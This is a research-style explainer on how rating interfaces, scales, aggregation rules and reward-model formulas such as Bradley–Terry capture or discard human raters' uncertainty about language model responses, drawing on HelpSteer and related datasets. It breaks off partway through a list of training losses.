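# Letting human raters express uncertainty about language model responses: interfaces and guidelines

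## How people's judgments of model responses are collected and used

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to read and judge the models' responses. These people are called raters, or "annotators" in much of the literature. The screens, questions, answer options and instructions that a rater sees and uses together make up the instrument. Developers use the judgments mainly to train models and to check automated judges. The training is mostly done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that steers a language model toward responses people prefer. An automated judge is usually another language model, and developers compare its scores with the raters' judgments to check whether it scores responses the way people would.

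Raters are often unsure, for example because they lack relevant knowledge or because two responses are about equally good. Whether anyone learns of their doubt depends on the rating interface and on what the developer does with the answers. Following one judgment from beginning to end is the easiest way to see this.

### From prompt to stored label

Commercial developers publish little about how they collect and use people's judgments of model responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; November 2026 edition) describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public collections. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents one of these datasets, which has about 40,000 comparisons, in enough detail to trace a single item.

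The team took a prompt from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 each write a response. Three to five raters then independently read the prompt and both responses. Each rater picked one of seven options: response 1 is much better, better or slightly better; response 2 is slightly better, better or much better; or neither response is valid. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters could search the internet but could not consult a language model.

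Each click is recorded as a number from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better). There is no 0 because there is no button for "equally good". The team then combined the raters' numbers into one score per item. It discarded any item that at least one rater had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining item, it kept the three closest ratings. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the item; otherwise, it averaged them and rounded to a whole number.

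Suppose two raters slightly prefer response 1 (−1 each), one slightly prefers response 2 (1), and one finds response 2 much better (3). Wang and colleagues would drop the 3 as an outlier and average the other three ratings to −1/3, which rounds to 0, a value that no rater could have chosen. They publish such items but leave them out when they train reward models.

There are decent reasons for these rules. Some raters misread the task, and reward models trained on the cleaned data beat the best earlier results by roughly ten percentage points on two standard tests. But the rules apply equally to careless answers and honest minority views, and no one can tell from the final number which of the two was involved.

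### Rating one response or comparing two

HelpSteer3-Preference uses pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and judges which is better. Raters can instead rate a single response, for instance from 1 ("incorrect or unhelpful") to 5 ("correct, clear, and notably helpful"), or with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons afterwards by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

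Raters who compare two responses don't have to decide what a "4" means, and comparing is much easier than writing an ideal answer. But a plain comparison only records which response is better. Even if both are wrong, raters have no way to say so.

The simplest comparison is a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one response even when unsure. Many instruments also let raters grade the strength of their preference, but these grades are not always kept. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training.

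### From labels to scores

The best-known use of these labels is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters write a prompt and choose between two responses, then used their choices to train a reward model that could make such choices automatically.

Raters never supply scores, only choices, so the developer needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. Write g for the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

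P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, g is 0 and the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the gap matters: scores of 5 and 4 make the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. If all 100 chose A, a larger gap always fits slightly better. In practice, the scores stay finite because one reward model has to fit thousands of items at once and developers stop training at some point. The estimated strength of a preference therefore depends only on how often raters choose each response, and a hesitant choice counts as much as a confident one.

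The developer then uses the reward model in place of the raters, training the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If τ is the strength of that penalty and g is the gap between two responses' scores, then at the optimum the odds of the better-scored response against the other rise by a factor of e^(g/τ). With τ at 0.1, a gap of just 0.2 makes the better-scored response about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. This is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors in merging raters' answers can look minor in the reward model and grow large in the finished product. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that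 this method has the same problem, because the pooled choices of many people yield one score that depends on how the developer pooled them, and there is no neutral "human preference" to recover.

Developers still need people for some of this work, even though models can now judge other models' responses. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated preference data about as good as human data, but that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Automated judges now do much of the routine scoring, while people still provide the reference labels used in the tests. To check a judge, a developer runs it on items that people have already labelled and counts how often the judgments match. If a rater was unsure but the label doesn't record it, a judge that disagrees with the label is counted as wrong.

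### What a forced choice loses

A hard label is a single answer for an item, such as A. A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Developers can get soft labels from people in two ways. They can collect hard labels from several raters and use the share who chose each answer, so that seven votes out of ten become 0.7, or they can ask each rater for probabilities and average them.

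Even with many raters, forced-choice votes may not reflect how uncertain the raters were. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) shows this with a simple example about labelling small photographs, and the same arithmetic applies to model responses. If every rater is 51% sure that response A is better and 49% sure that B is, all of them will pick A when forced to choose. A hundred raters will then produce a hundred votes for A, and the data will show unanimous support for a response that each rater only slightly preferred.

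Hiring another hundred raters only adds a hundred more votes for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a true probability of 0.51 corresponds to a score gap of only 0.04, but the unanimous vote pushes the gap as high as training allows. An automated judge that picks B on this item is marked completely wrong.

A conscientious rater who is told to choose the better response and leans slightly toward A will choose A every time. The Bradley–Terry model more or less assumes that raters instead choose at random in proportion to their beliefs, so that a rater who is 51% confident in A picks B 49 times in 100. If raters did this, the share of votes for each response would reflect their uncertainty.

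Real raters also differ from one another, so on a close item some will lean toward B, and the split in votes gives some information about their uncertainty. How much it gives depends on how varied the raters are. The split is also ambiguous, because 70 votes to 30 could come from a hundred people who were all unsure or from two groups who were both certain.

### Measuring agreement

Developers who collect several answers per item usually report how well the raters agree. The raw percentage overstates this, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kraus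 and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when raters see different items.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance. On a six-point scale, two raters one step apart add 1 to the total disagreement, raters two steps apart add 4, and raters at opposite ends, five steps apart, add 25. Wang and colleagues chose this version so that two raters who each called a different response "much better" would count as disagreeing far more than two who each called a different response "slightly better". They obtained a kappa of 0.890, which is very high by the usual standards.

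This score can be high even when raters are quite undecided about which response is better. If one rater answers "response 1 is slightly better" and another answers "response 2 is slightly better", the weighting treats this as almost full agreement, even though the two raters chose different winners. Wang and colleagues also attribute the score partly to their own filtering, which had removed outlying answers and the most contested items. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues more generally that the surest way to raise an agreement score is to remove the people or answers that diverge.

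Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using rules designed to maximise agreement. The raters agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Who the raters are and how they earn their pay

Large developers mostly buy judgments from specialist companies. Two such companies supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. According to Lambert, a small contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. Academic researchers more often use open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Toloka, where people choose short tasks posted by "requesters".

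Workers are paid by the piece or by the hour. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid people $0.26 for each pair of news articles they compared. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) paid $12 an hour for labelling interview quotations and accepted only workers with at least 95% of their earlier work approved. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those given a time estimate for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

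At the upper end of the market, developers now recruit professionals to write detailed grading criteria as well as judge responses. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist who looked into an advertisement offering $45 an hour and up but found it suspicious and closed the page. Some weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply. The vendor, Mercor, required monitoring software on her computer. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it had been cancelled.

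Some raters click through without reading, so requesters have good reason to check their work. A common method is the attention check, an item with a known answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, placed three checks in every bundle of 30 posts, each with an explicit instruction to select a particular label, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed two. This kind of check does not penalize honest raters who are unsure.

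Checks that compare a rater with other raters can reduce the pay for a minority opinion, even a well-argued one. In *CrossNews-UA*, a rater whose answer failed the majority-vote check received $0.15 instead of $0.26 (42% less), and only if they had left a valid comment. This was generous by the standards of the field, and raters could also appeal.

On Mechanical Turk, a requester could refuse to pay for finished work, give no reason and keep the work anyway. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which reduced their access to better jobs. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed what 391 workers wrote about these terms. The workers protected themselves by picking short, concrete tasks with obvious acceptance criteria, and some put more effort into avoiding rejection than into quality. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found similar caution in an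 experiment. Of 267 workers who could see their rating and knew they had to keep it above 96%, 200 quit once it fell below that threshold.

The threat of rejection is weaker in some places than these terms suggest. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which had Mechanical Turk workers label Reddit posts, reports that many requesters hesitate to reject work because workers also review requesters. That project identified careless workers by their low agreement scores and deleted their labels instead of rejecting their work.

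All this could discourage raters from admitting doubt. Raters paid by the piece earn less when they hesitate. An answer of "unsure" cannot match the majority when everyone else picked a side, and workers who do not know the acceptance criteria will try to guess them. Munir and colleagues find such guessing in studies of workers in poorer countries, who suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants" for fear of not getting paid.

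For people who compare model responses, however, the link is still mostly inferred. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence on their working conditions is limited, and most of the studies above concern other kinds of crowd work. In a more closely related case, Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported that a policy change required contract raters evaluating Google's AI responses to rate them even when they lacked the necessary knowledge, and to add a note saying so. Because the note is separate from the rating, the rater's doubt reaches the training data only if someone connects the two.

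## What a hesitant answer can mean

A rater who hesitates between two responses and then clicks "response A is slightly better" can be in any of at least six states of mind, which call for different reactions from the developer. Sometimes the developer can just record a small preference. At other times the click is nearly useless until someone finds a better-qualified rater or rewrites the instructions.

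### Six reasons to hesitate

A rater may answer "slightly better" because the difference in quality is small. Suppose two responses both explain correctly how to descale a kettle, but only response A includes a reminder to rinse it afterwards. If the rater is sure that A is better, but only slightly, the answer describes their judgment exactly and doesn't indicate doubt.

A rater with low confidence doubts their own judgment. For example, a rater might have four minutes to compare two 1,500-word itineraries for a week in Japan. One itinerary may be far better because its train connections work and the other's don't, but the rater has only skimmed both. Whichever one the rater leans toward, that preference could easily be wrong, and another ten minutes would help.

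A rater who finds two poems equally good is indifferent, but must still pick one under forced choice. An indifferent rater can be confident in that judgment, and may have read both poems three times. A rater may instead be torn between poems with different merits, such as one that is funny and one that is moving. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by fixing a clumsy rhyme in one of the poems and asking again. An indifferent rater will prefer the improved poem, while a torn rater will probably still struggle to choose.

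Missing knowledge is harder to deal with. If two responses offer proofs that an equation has no whole-number solutions, and one proof contains a fatal error, a rater without the mathematics can judge only by layout and tone, even after rereading both. The responses differ greatly in quality, but the rater's leaning carries almost no information about that difference. Raters probably face this more often than they used to, because models now write proofs, programs and technical analyses that many crowd workers cannot check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2025) that errors can be hard to detect during annotation even in ordinary chatbot conversations.

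A rater may hesitate because the prompt is unclear. A user in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the dataset described earlier, wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described a robust and scalable server in the first person. The other printed a database command prompt and asked what to do next. Each response suits one reading of the request, and a rater who notices both readings has little basis for choosing between them.

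Finally, a rater can be certain and still expect other people to disagree. In MultiPref, another public dataset, a user asked what concepts the model would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal, while the other engaged with the question. A rater may firmly prefer the second but answer only "slightly better" because they expect many colleagues to favour the refusal. Where pay depends on matching the majority, raters also have a financial reason to consider what their colleagues will choose.

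These states often occur together, since missing knowledge and unclear prompts both usually lower confidence. They are still worth separating, because more time helps raters judge the itineraries and expertise helps them judge the proofs, but neither helps them judge the poems.

### Ambiguous and vague instructions

Unclear rating criteria cause the same trouble as unclear prompts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call instructions ambiguous if they don't give enough information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if they don't show where to draw the line. In their example of ambiguity, raters decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the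 Second World War and answer yes. Both answers belong in the item's response set. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate.

The word "helpful" is ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may then answer firmly and consistently for weeks, so showing them the same items twice will not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

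A guideline writer can remove ambiguity by saying which meaning applies, but vagueness is harder to remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, a speaker can choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word without departing from its literal use, but cannot settle a vague word's borderline cases that way. Suppose the guideline asks for "concise" responses. Even if the writer explains that this means short rather than free of repetition, raters will still wonder whether 180 words is short. A limit of 150 words would settle this only by replacing the original idea with a different one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) likewise observes that defining the terms in the written criteria developers give to automated judges removes ambiguity but may leave the vagueness in place.

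Vagueness also produces patterns that look like noise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Vagueness* models the word "tall" with a threshold that is normally distributed around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then counts as tall half the time, a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time, and a man of 190 cm about 98% of the time. The same S-shaped curve describes raters' verdicts on whether a response is "too long", with word count in place of height. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a very similar curve. A developer who sees verdicts shift gradually therefore can't tell whether raters perceive quality imprecisely or perceive it precisely but apply different cut-offs.

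The Stanford entry also distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question has an answer but the available means can't find it, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete and no inquiry will settle it. The rater facing two proofs has a relative case, and hiring a mathematician solves it. Whether 180 words is concise is an absolute case, so hiring an expert wouldn't help.

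### Why choices cannot separate strength from noise

The Bradley–Terry model, as set out earlier, has only one quantity for each pair, the gap g between two scores. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version in which some prompts are noisier than others. Each time a rater judges a response, the impression it makes equals its true score plus a random error, and the size of that error depends on the prompt. Write q for this noise scale. Then

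P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/q))

The probability is about 0.73 when the gap and the noise are both 1, and also when they are both 3, because the formula depends only on the ratio g/q. If the gap stays at 1 and the noise rises to 3, the probability falls to 0.58.

Neither one choice nor a thousand can show whether a rater faced a small difference that people judge fairly consistently or a large one that they judge inconsistently. A thousand choices would establish that the probability is close to 0.73, so the ratio of gap to noise, g/q, is close to 1, but any gap and noise in that ratio fit equally well. Comparing more responses to the same prompt doesn't help, because doubling all the gaps along with the noise leaves every probability unchanged.

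Ordinary training fixes the noise at 1 for every prompt, so it assigns a gap of 1 in both cases. Under the formula given earlier for training with a penalty, a gap of 1 and a penalty strength of 1 multiply the odds of the better response by about 2.7. If the true gap is 3, the factor should be about 20. If the pair is a valid and an invalid proof, the language model therefore learns far too little from it.

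Separating the two quantities takes outside information about strength. Khorasani and colleagues consider a model in which each comparison has a known margin m, the amount by which one response should beat the other, and yields the value (g − m)/q. Suppose that two comparisons of the same responses have margins of 1 and 2 and yield 0.5 and 0. Then g and q must both be 2. One comparison alone would give one equation with two unknowns. They prove a general condition for when such margins are enough, but add that it doesn't apply directly to real data, because raters' strength labels don't supply the values in the equations and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses.

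The team therefore pools information across prompts and uses a small network to estimate the noise from each prompt's features. A language model trained this way, with a further correction for response length, beat one trained with ordinary direct preference optimization in 68% of comparisons on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a reward model. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the network's estimates may reflect rater uncertainty, hard tasks, unclear prompts or errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it. The estimates may be good enough for training, but they can't be taken as a measure of raters' doubt.

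*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when raters have different preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how those preferences are distributed. For example, suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all raters were indifferent and clicked at random. Complete rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B would always come second in the divided group. If each rater judges only one pair, that information is not collected.

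### Why raters disagree with one another

The votes don't show why raters split, so Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in the responses. They used MultiPref, in which four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. They also used about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. They inferred preferences from these scores, treating a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

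A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering.

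The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
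| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal against compliance | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mostly from personal preference and unclear tasks, and much less from raters' mistakes. The broad conclusion is convincing, but the exact shares are rough. The team built the categories on 100 pairs per dataset and tested them on 50 more, where three of the researchers agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also inferred raters' motives from the texts. A rater who chose the longer response may have liked the detail, or may have been unable to check either answer and taken length as a sign of quality.

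Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect the disagreement. Ideally, a contested pair would get a smaller score gap than a pair on which everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote didn't help (0.438 and 0.489).

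The researchers got better results by giving each response a range of possible scores, with a mean and a spread. They treated a score difference under 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference, then fitted the model to the share of raters who gave each answer. AUROC rose to 0.615 and 0.582 with no loss of accuracy in predicting the preferred response. A related method reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is an improvement but still makes it a weak detector.

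Like the known margins in the previous section, the fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 supply units for measuring the spread. Using them also means assuming that all raters mean the same thing by "slightly". *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a study of app screens, found that one participant used the two "much better" options for 0.17% of pairs and another for 93.67%.

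Automated judges picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a judge with a standard prompt did so for 73.8% of the pairs raters disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When raters were split between a refusal and a compliant answer, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94.

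The models in those experiments date from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble with individual preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. The researchers gave an automated judge the same details and tested it only on pairs where the user had found one answer much better. It picked that answer 59.6% of the time.

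### Doubt within a single rater

Disagreement between people doesn't show that any of them was unsure. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, treats uncertainty within one person and disagreement between people as separate things to measure. Chen calls the first "ambiguity", using the term much more broadly than Guerdan does. As with the 70–30 vote described earlier, single answers don't show which of the two caused a split.

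In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023), people rated word pairs for similarity and online comments for toxicity by marking a range on a scale instead of a point. A wide range indicated personal doubt, and ranges far apart indicated disagreement between raters. Raters then got more context for items with wide ranges and discussed items they disagreed on. Among the 10% of items with the most personal doubt, context reduced it by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed items, discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. In simulations, using only context or only discussion for every item reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

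Another approach is to ask the same person twice. Peng and colleagues had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, then invited them back to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split 10–10 or 11–9. The 13 who returned could change their choices but kept 92.7% of them. They could see their earlier answers, which surely encouraged consistency. Still, 20 people can evidently split evenly without all being undecided.

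*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar result for text. Raters judged how similar two responses were, and their judgments were highly stable when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. But agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329.

Preferences between responses look less stable. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 58.6% for pairs they had first rated "slightly better" and 73.9% for those they had rated "much better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people and pairs it could be chance.

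Different kinds of uncertainty could produce the 68%. Ignoring ties, a rater who favours one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time would give matching answers in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. So would a rater who is certain about 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Every label from the first rater contains some information, while nearly two thirds of the second rater's labels contain none.

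Ghafouri and colleagues try to sort unstable answers by cause. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers because the form requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Some answers come from measurement failures, such as careless reading. The rest are genuine preferences, which may still be weak.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer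 about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

These shares describe only answers selected for being inconsistent, and the classification depends on how the researchers read the content. The greeting's inconsistent ratings could also come from an unclear scale. A rater whose opinion of the greeting hasn't changed might give it 50 on Monday, meaning "nothing special", and 100 on Tuesday, meaning "nothing wrong".

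In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency did not average out the way random noise would. But Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters produces better reward models, and the result does not show that the consistent raters were right about harm.

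### What the judgment is for

Which of these doubts a developer needs to know about depends on why they are asking raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

If raters extend the designers' judgment, they should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's team described its 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The only doubt that matters then is about company policy, and the rater should be able to ask about it. It doesn't matter whether the rater likes the refusal or expects the public to like it.

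A rater's judgment about a fact, such as whether the compliant answer contains false statements, is only as reliable as the rater's knowledge, so low confidence and missing knowledge matter most for these questions. Coyne notes that majority voting can be defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a confident tone misleads them so that each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more raters makes the majority less accurate. Raters who know they cannot check an answer therefore need a way to say so.

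Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks. When they do, a rater's expectation that others would disagree is part of the answer, though it would be a distraction in a factual question. Coyne recommends keeping the share of raters on each side and not using agreement scores for quality control, because raters should disagree when the public does.

Under the authority model, raters act as a randomly chosen, representative "mini-legislature" that decides how the system should behave. Like voters, they don't need to believe that their choice is objectively correct. Indifferent raters can reasonably abstain, and confident raters in the minority have no reason to soften their answers.

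Coyne argues that many instructions leave raters unsure which role they have. InstructGPT's raters were told that their job was to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". They could take that to mean following company policy, personal conviction or community standards. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, a dataset in which people have answered different questions, and suggests that it may partly explain the low agreement between raters. This is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to test it.

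The role given to raters also affects how to treat unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues advise excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which makes sense if judgments are evidence but is harder to justify if raters have authority. Elections count the votes of people who decided in the booth, and a developer who removed the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms would leave the decision to a group with stricter views on harm.

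## Degrees of preference, from "slightly better" to "much better"

Developers have let raters grade their preferences since at least 2020. A graded scale keeps some of the information that a forced choice discards, because a rater who barely prefers response A can click a different button from one who finds response B hopeless. But the best-known datasets word their scales differently. Raters report the strength of their preference on some scales and their confidence on others, and Meta's raters had to use one button for both.

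### Strength or confidence

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters compared two summaries of the same Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

For each rater, the researchers then found the confidence level above which they could expect that person's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only answers above this threshold to decide which reward model was best. They trained on all the answers, because low-confidence ones were less useful but still better to include than to omit. Over the whole training set, raters and researchers preferred the same summary about 73% of the time.

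Anthropic's 2022 scale had eight points, but the team kept only the winner of each comparison, so a rating's distance from the middle of the scale had no effect on training.

For *Llama 2*, Meta switched to asking raters how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The options were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The last option could be chosen by a rater who studied both responses and found almost no difference, or by one who has no idea which is better.

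NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) dropped the word "unsure". Raters called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no button for a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the 2025 successor described earlier, kept this wording. These scales measure strength of preference, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* also used the ratings to infer doubt. It left pairs with an average score near zero out of training because such averages indicate "low-confidence preferences".

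The same thing happened in *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), which asked seven people which of two AI-generated video clips was better. The options were "much better", "clearly better" and "slightly better". The paper describes these as confidence levels, and its dataset stores them as 3, 2 and 1.

Two raters from the earlier examples show why the wording matters. One is sure that a kettle response is slightly better, and the other can't tell which of two proofs is wrong.

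| Scale | Kettle: small difference, rater sure | Proofs: large difference, rater unsure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2020) | Near one end | Near the middle |
| Llama 2 | "Slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | "Slightly better" | No accurate answer, so probably "slightly better" |
| WorldJen | "Slightly better" | No accurate answer, so probably "slightly better" |

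On the strength scales, both raters can easily choose the same button. A developer who takes that button to mean "small difference" will interpret the kettle rating correctly but badly misread the one for the proofs. OpenAI's scale distinguishes the two raters, but a rater who is sure about a trivial difference gives the same answer as one who is sure about a huge difference.

### How raters used the HelpSteer2 scale

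Three to five raters judged each pair of responses in HelpSteer2-Preference. Their raw answers had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. After filtering, the data they trained on had a kappa of 0.878.

They published the distribution of overall scores, calculated with the same averaging rule as in HelpSteer3. Adding up their percentages gives the following picture:

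| Overall score | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Response 1 better or much better | 21.7% |
| Response 1 slightly better | 14.8% |
| 0 | 21.9% |
| Response 2 slightly better | 18.5% |
| Response 2 better or much better | 23.1% |

The most common score is 0, although no rater could choose it. The team's filter allows a spread of at most two points, so votes for opposite responses can remain together only if they are −1 and 1. When a pair with three votes has a score of 0, all three raters must therefore have answered "slightly better", with one preferring a different response from the other two.

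NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the documentation page for the successor dataset, explains a score of 0 as "about the same". The score comes from three raters who each saw a slight difference but split two to one over which response was better. The responses may often be about the same, but no rater gave that answer.

Raters favoured the second response a little more often than the first, by 41.6% to 36.5%. The "slightly better" scores account for 3.7 points of this 5.1-point gap, as one would expect if the order of the responses swayed raters who had almost no preference. Wang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters' separate helpfulness scores also favour the second response by a similar amount, which fits this explanation.

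The strength of a preference can also vary for reasons unrelated to how large the difference between responses looks. In an example that NVIDIA published with HelpSteer3, a user asks for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. All three raters preferred response 1, but one rated it "much better" and called it a complete solution, one rated it "better", and one rated it "slightly better" and wrote that it needed some improvements.

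People who wrote separate feedback on the same program disagreed about whether its code was correct. One of them noticed that they disagreed because the prompt doesn't specify whether "first letter" means the first letter before or after the reversal. The released score of −2 ("response 1 is better") may therefore be an average over two interpretations of the prompt, although it looks like a compromise between three degrees of the same preference.

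### Three ways to train on strength

A reward model learns by making a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to what the raters chose. Let g be the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one, and let m be the strength of the preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The three losses are then

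- plain: −ln σ(g)
- margin: −ln σ(g − m)
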